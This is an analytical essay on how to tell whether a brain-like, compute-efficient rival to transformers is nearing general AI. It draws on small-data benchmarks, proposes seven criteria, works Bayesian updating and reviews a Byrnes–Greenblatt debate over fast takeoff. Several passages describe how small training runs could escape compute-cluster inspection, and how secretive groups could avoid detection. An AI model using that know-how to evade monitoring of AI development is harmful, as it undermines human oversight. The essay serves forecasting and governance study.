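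The LessWrong essay estimates that training would take at least 1,000 times the computation that the best gaming chips offer. If that means 1,000 such chips running for two weeks, the minimum is about 10²³ FLOP, less than twice Byrnes's upper limit. The essay predicts that limits on large computing clusters will remain useful, but a run near this minimum would need only about 200 H100s, which inspectors could easily miss. The limits would work only if training actually required much more computation. Slowrun's results suggest that known methods would, but they provide little evidence about a method that works as Byrnes imagines.

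## Which results would signal that a rival method is close

Conventional transformers or their close relatives lead almost everywhere in the five cases. The last column of the table compares the computation each leader used with what the usual method needs for the same result, where a comparison exists.

| Test | Fixed | Free | Leader | Conventional transformer? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
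| BabyLM | 10 or 100 million words, ten epochs | Design, choice of text, computation per word | GPT-BERT (2025) | Yes, with a second training exercise | Fell, compared with GPT-2 |
| Slowrun | 100 million tokens | Epochs, model size, computation | q0 | Yes, with hundreds of snapshots averaged | Rose about 400-fold |
| Head-camera video | At most 868 hours of BabyView | Training task, design, computation | Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) | Yes, with a new training task | No like-for-like figure |
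| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Unfamiliar puzzles, two attempts | All earlier training | GPT-5.5 among company models, Fields Model in the contest | GPT-5.5 yes; contest entries also use symbolic reasoning | Running cost fell; no figure for training |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games, moves counted | All earlier training, reasoning between moves | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | Rose; GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP to train |

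BabyLM is the only row where both data and training computation clearly fell, though its baseline, GPT-2, is weak. GPT-BERT needed a tenth of GPT-2's text and, because both models made ten passes over their text, about a tenth of the computation or less.

### Seven criteria

A high score on one of these tests is weak evidence that a rival method is close, because improved versions of today's methods keep getting high scores too. On grammar, for example, Wilcox et al. (2025), who organize BabyLM, conclude that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet through mechanisms that people could plausibly use.

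The seven criteria below synthesize the five cases. They are not an established standard, and their thresholds are judgments. Each comes with a test researchers could run now. The cost estimates use the price Q Labs paid for its first Slowrun entry, about $2 per H100-hour.

A compute-efficient rival should need **less data without more computation**. Slowrun's best entry used 92% less text, but it took so much extra computation that it would not shrink the clusters inspectors look for. A stricter contest could keep Slowrun's 100 million tokens and cap each entry at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly what a nanochat model with a billion parameters uses on a billion tokens. A run would take about four H100-hours and cost $8. A loss of 3.05 would signal that a rival is close, because the entry would have matched the nanochat model with the same computation and a tenth of the text. Current methods are partway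 there. Slowrun's 15-minute record took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to what nanochat needs for the same loss, and used 4.4 times less text.

**A steeper scaling curve** would matter more than a large gain at one size, because the advantage would keep growing. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) shows one way to test for this. It compares an ordinary transformer with a modified one, training both on seven amounts of text, from about 2 to 40 billion tokens, and fitting a separate curve to each. The modified model did better at all seven, and its curve levels off at a loss of 2.90 instead of 2.94.

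A twentyfold range is too narrow to detect a modest difference in slope. Suppose a new method had an exponent of 0.285, compared with the 0.235 that the Stanford team found for its recipes. Over that range, the ratio between the two methods' excess losses would change by only 16%. Over a thousandfold range, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the saving in data would grow more than fourfold, for example from 3x to 13x. Growth that large would signal that a rival method is close if the baseline were a well-tuned transformer. The largest run would cost about $80 with a billion-parameter model.

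People also use **one learner for language, vision and games**. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes observes that eight billion people share basically one brain design, and that someone who wants to do industrial design or operate an unfamiliar robot can just work out how. Researchers could train one program, with the same settings throughout, on BabyLM's 100 million words, BabyView's video and the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The result would signal that a rival method is close if the program matched GPT-BERT on grammar and ZWM on motion, and completed most of the games within five times the human baseline, the point at which ARC Prize stops official runs. The training data must be limited because transformers can already handle all three after vast pretraining.

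BabyLM models have not yet shown robust **in-context learning from about 100 million words**. A model in the Strict track would pass this test if it did as well on the contest's seven reading tasks with a few examples in its prompt as it does after fine-tuning on thousands. Some prompts should use invented words and rules, so that the model can't rely on something it read in training. Early experiments would need very little compute. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* reports that competitive models for the 10-million-word track train in minutes on one chip. Researchers should run the same prompts on Slowrun's models. If those models can pass just by training repeatedly on the same text, a pass by a BabyLM model would be weaker evidence of a new method.

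**Keeping new skills after training** is routine for people. GPT-6 Astra's weights don't change while it plays, so it loses what it has learned about a game once someone deletes its notes and the conversation. Testers could have a system play the 25 public games in sequence, delete all its notes and recordings, and then have it play the first few again. It would pass if it needed about as few moves as in its best earlier attempt and its scores on older skills had not dropped. The testers would have to limit its storage, because otherwise it could keep a copy of each solution. Byrnes also points out that a system that never stops learning might fail a test and work out the answer later, so its score could soon be out of date.

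A small system should also get **no help from larger pretrained models**. Such help is easy to overlook, and a system can win BabyLM with it because the main tracks allow teacher models. Entrants could list every model that wrote, selected, translated or labeled their training data, and another team could retrain the system without those models' help. The result would count if the retrained system kept most of the gain. An AI that only suggested the algorithm or wrote the code would be acceptable, because the finished learner would not depend on that AI's training data.

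Finally, a claim should hold up under **ablation by outsiders**. ARC Prize did this for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) did it for the Tiny Recursive Model. For a new system, outsiders could replace the novel part with an ordinary transformer of the same size, tune it equally well and give it the same compute. The claim would hold up if this removed at least half of the system's gain on hidden test questions.

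### How existing results score

| Criterion | GPT-BERT (2025) | q0 | ZWM | HRM and TRM | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less data without more computation | Partly | No | Unclear | On puzzles only | No |
| Steeper scaling curve | No sign | No sign | No result | No result | No result |
| One learner for language, vision and games | No | No | No | No | Only after vast pretraining |
| In-context learning from 100 million words | No | No result | Does not apply | No | No |
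| Keeps new skills | No result | No result | No result | No | No |
| No help from larger models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ablation by outsiders | Partly | No | No | Yes, but the claim failed | No |

Nearly all the passes are for avoiding help from larger models. This criterion is a check on a result, and passing it doesn't signal a new method, because an ordinary GPT-2 trained on BabyLM's corpus would pass too.

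HRM came closest on data and computation, but it can solve only the kind of puzzle it trained on. GPT-BERT gets only a "partly" for outside ablation because Lucas Charpentier, who helped create it, is also one of the organizers who retrained it. Mandal and colleagues ran q0's ablations themselves, and ZWM's developers also ran their own.

Neither GPT-BERT nor the methods behind Slowrun have shown a steeper curve, and no small system has shown in-context learning or lasting new skills.

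The early transformer would have met only some of these criteria. Its steeper curve shows up even in small networks, but in-context learning appeared only with far more data, and transformers still don't retain what they learn from a prompt. A real breakthrough could therefore meet only one or two of the criteria at first. A steeper curve deserves particular attention because it is the only one that would probably have identified the transformer early.

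### How far one good result should move a reader

Readers can use Bayes' rule to decide how much a result should change their minds. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that a rival method is close to general capability. Then a small system meets one of the criteria. The reader thinks this would happen half the time if a rival were close and a tenth of the time if none were, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5.

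new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (2/98) × 5 ≈ 0.10

Odds of 0.10 correspond to a probability of about 9%, and counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 possible situations, a rival is close in 20. The good result appears in 10 of those 20 and in 98 of the other 980. A rival is therefore close in 10 of the 108 situations with that result, or about 9%.

The result has more than quadrupled the probability, but a false alarm is still ten times as likely as a real one. What happens next matters more:

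| Illustrative evidence after the first good result | Further likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 9% |
| Outsiders find an ordinary explanation | 1/4 | 2.5% |
| The same system meets two more criteria, for partly overlapping reasons | 2, then 2 | 29% |
| It meets two more criteria in independent tests | 5, then 5 | 72% |

A likelihood ratio of 5 is too high if the reader hears only about the most striking of many entries. BabyLM's 10-million-word leaderboard had 127 entries at one point in 2026. If each had an independent 1% chance of looking like a breakthrough through luck or error, the chance that at least one did would be 72%. Even if a real rival produced a striking entry 95% of the time, the ratio would be only about 1.3, which would raise a 2% probability to 2.6%.

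### A false alarm

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) was announced in June 2025, and YouTube videos about it drew more than 475,000 views. It appeared to need much less data and computation than large models, and it had no help from those models. A reader who had put the chance that a rival method was close at 2% could reasonably have raised it to about 9%.

ARC Prize then tested HRM on hidden puzzles. HRM still scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, while ARC Prize thought a model that had only overfitted the public puzzles might have scored 10% or less. HRM's ability was real, which slightly favored the developers' claim. Its 2% score on ARC-AGI-2 counted against that claim, because a general way of reasoning should have carried over better to harder puzzles of the same kind.

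The ablations were the strongest evidence against treating HRM as a sign of a rival method, because they showed that most of its performance came from familiar techniques rather than its brain-inspired design. By this point, the reader's estimate of the probability that a rival method was close should have fallen back to about 2%.

HRM was useful research, even though its results turned out not to be a sign that copying the brain's organization had produced a new kind of learner. ARC Prize's test of it on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles took only about nine hours to run.

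### The case for expecting little warning

A year without good results is reassuring only if a rival method that was close would probably have produced some. In the illustrative example, a close rival has a 50% chance of producing a visible result in a year, so a year without one lowers the probability that a rival is close from 2% to 1.1%. If that chance were only 10%, the same as when no rival is close, the probability would stay at 2%.

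Byrnes gives reasons to think that the useful warning could be very short. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates how long a new method would take to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He starts the clock when the method first does something clearly relevant to general AI, such as helping with AI research or opening up a large new market. From there he expects 0 to 30 person-years of research, taking at most about two years. At the low end, a single training run might cover the whole distance. *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a scenario, has the corresponding step take millions of person-years. Byrnes argues as follows:

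1. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like method would have to build up its understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did with chess.
2. Any obstacle that could keep such a method from superintelligence would also keep it from doing useful intellectual work. By the time it can do that work, its developers have solved the hard problems.
3. Once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, some 100,000 neuroscience papers can help them fill in the details.
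4. They can then improve on the brain by adding neurons, running the system faster and making copies that share what they learn.

Byrnes does not expect the developers to release products along the way. They would need little computation, perhaps ten H100s, so they would need little early revenue. Engineers could also achieve more by improving the system than by preparing a weak version for customers.

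He compares the method's likely status shortly before superintelligence to that of probabilistic programming today. That field has a few benchmark wins, some commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters, but most people ignore it. If he is right, small successes might be visible in advance, but they would look much like HRM's.

A secretive group could run the tests above in private, for between $8 and a few thousand dollars, and learn the results long before anyone else. It need not enter a contest, and entering could give away its method, since ARC Prize requires winners to publish their code. The early work is more likely to be visible. Byrnes says that researchers looking for a new method currently experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code, and he doubts that governments could stop them. Ideas from public contests can also spread quickly. Muon, an optimizer from a contest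 to train a small language model as fast as possible, is now used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

### Why others expect visible intermediate systems

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Byrnes beneath the post. Greenblatt expects a weaker version of any new method to come first, and thinks developers could combine it with language models or train it to imitate people. Either would make it useful earlier and at a lower level of ability. He also expects developers to make up for immature algorithms with more computation. He thinks somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

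Byrnes challenged believers in a slow path to name a bottleneck that would let a method do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt names efficiency, since an early system might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. He adds that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet took many years of research to reach their present level.

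The two also disagree about games. Greenblatt points out that programs took years to go from matching ordinary chess and Go players to beating the best, and estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play. Byrnes compares today's language models to the older Go programs that AlphaGo overtook with a new approach. Greenblatt replies that, on this analogy, language models would first automate a large share of human work, and the new method would then need vast computing resources and a year or two to beat the best people.

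Another commenter argued that because evolution proceeds in small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain's method probably combines several innovations, perhaps 20. Researchers who had found only a few of them might already have a weak or very expensive general AI. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but a person copying a modern one piece by piece might find that nothing works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes responded that a partial copy of the brain may do nothing that language models can't already do, so its early stages would not impress anyone.

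Byrnes thinks imitation would hold a brain-like system back. He says a person who hears something confusing tries to understand it, while a language model learns to repeat it. Greenblatt answers that people do learn by imitation and that a modified method could make more use of human data than the brain does.

Greenblatt gives a 3% chance to the most extreme outcome, in which a team with computing power equal to fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. That figure excludes much of what Byrnes has in mind, such as a small team that takes a year. Greenblatt also gives a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there is a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress, and says partial automation makes such jumps more plausible.

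Language models improved gradually over many years, which supports Greenblatt's view. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes objects that this is partly because they depend on data and computation in a way that a brain-like method would not. His own judgment about language models has a mixed record. In early 2026 he told Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that he no longer says they will plateau and that their abilities would probably have surprised him. He still thinks they will never match people in some respects, especially in fields far from their training data. The evidence favors some visible intermediate stage, but it comes from one family of methods and can't rule out a faster path for another.

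The signs to watch depend on whether Greenblatt or Byrnes is right. If Greenblatt is right, the intermediate systems would probably use large clusters and might include pretrained language models, so they would fail several of the criteria above. General benchmarks and monitoring computing clusters would be better ways to detect them. If Byrnes is right, small experiments might be the only public sign. Contests that restrict data would then be useful, because a new method could get noticed without outperforming leading language models.

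Today's small-data contests might still undervalue a brain-like learner. Slowrun scores models on predicting text, a task at which even GPT-2 appears to beat people, and BLiMP depends on the probabilities a model gives to sentences. Byrnes expects the new method to come from reinforcement learning, which he described to Liron as "kind of a forgotten backwater these days". ARC-AGI-3 suits such a learner better because it scores actions, but its leaderboards mix systems that learn from play with ones that were pretrained on much of the internet. A separate division for systems with no language pretraining would fix this, and StochasticGoose's result in the 2025 preview could serve as its first baseline.
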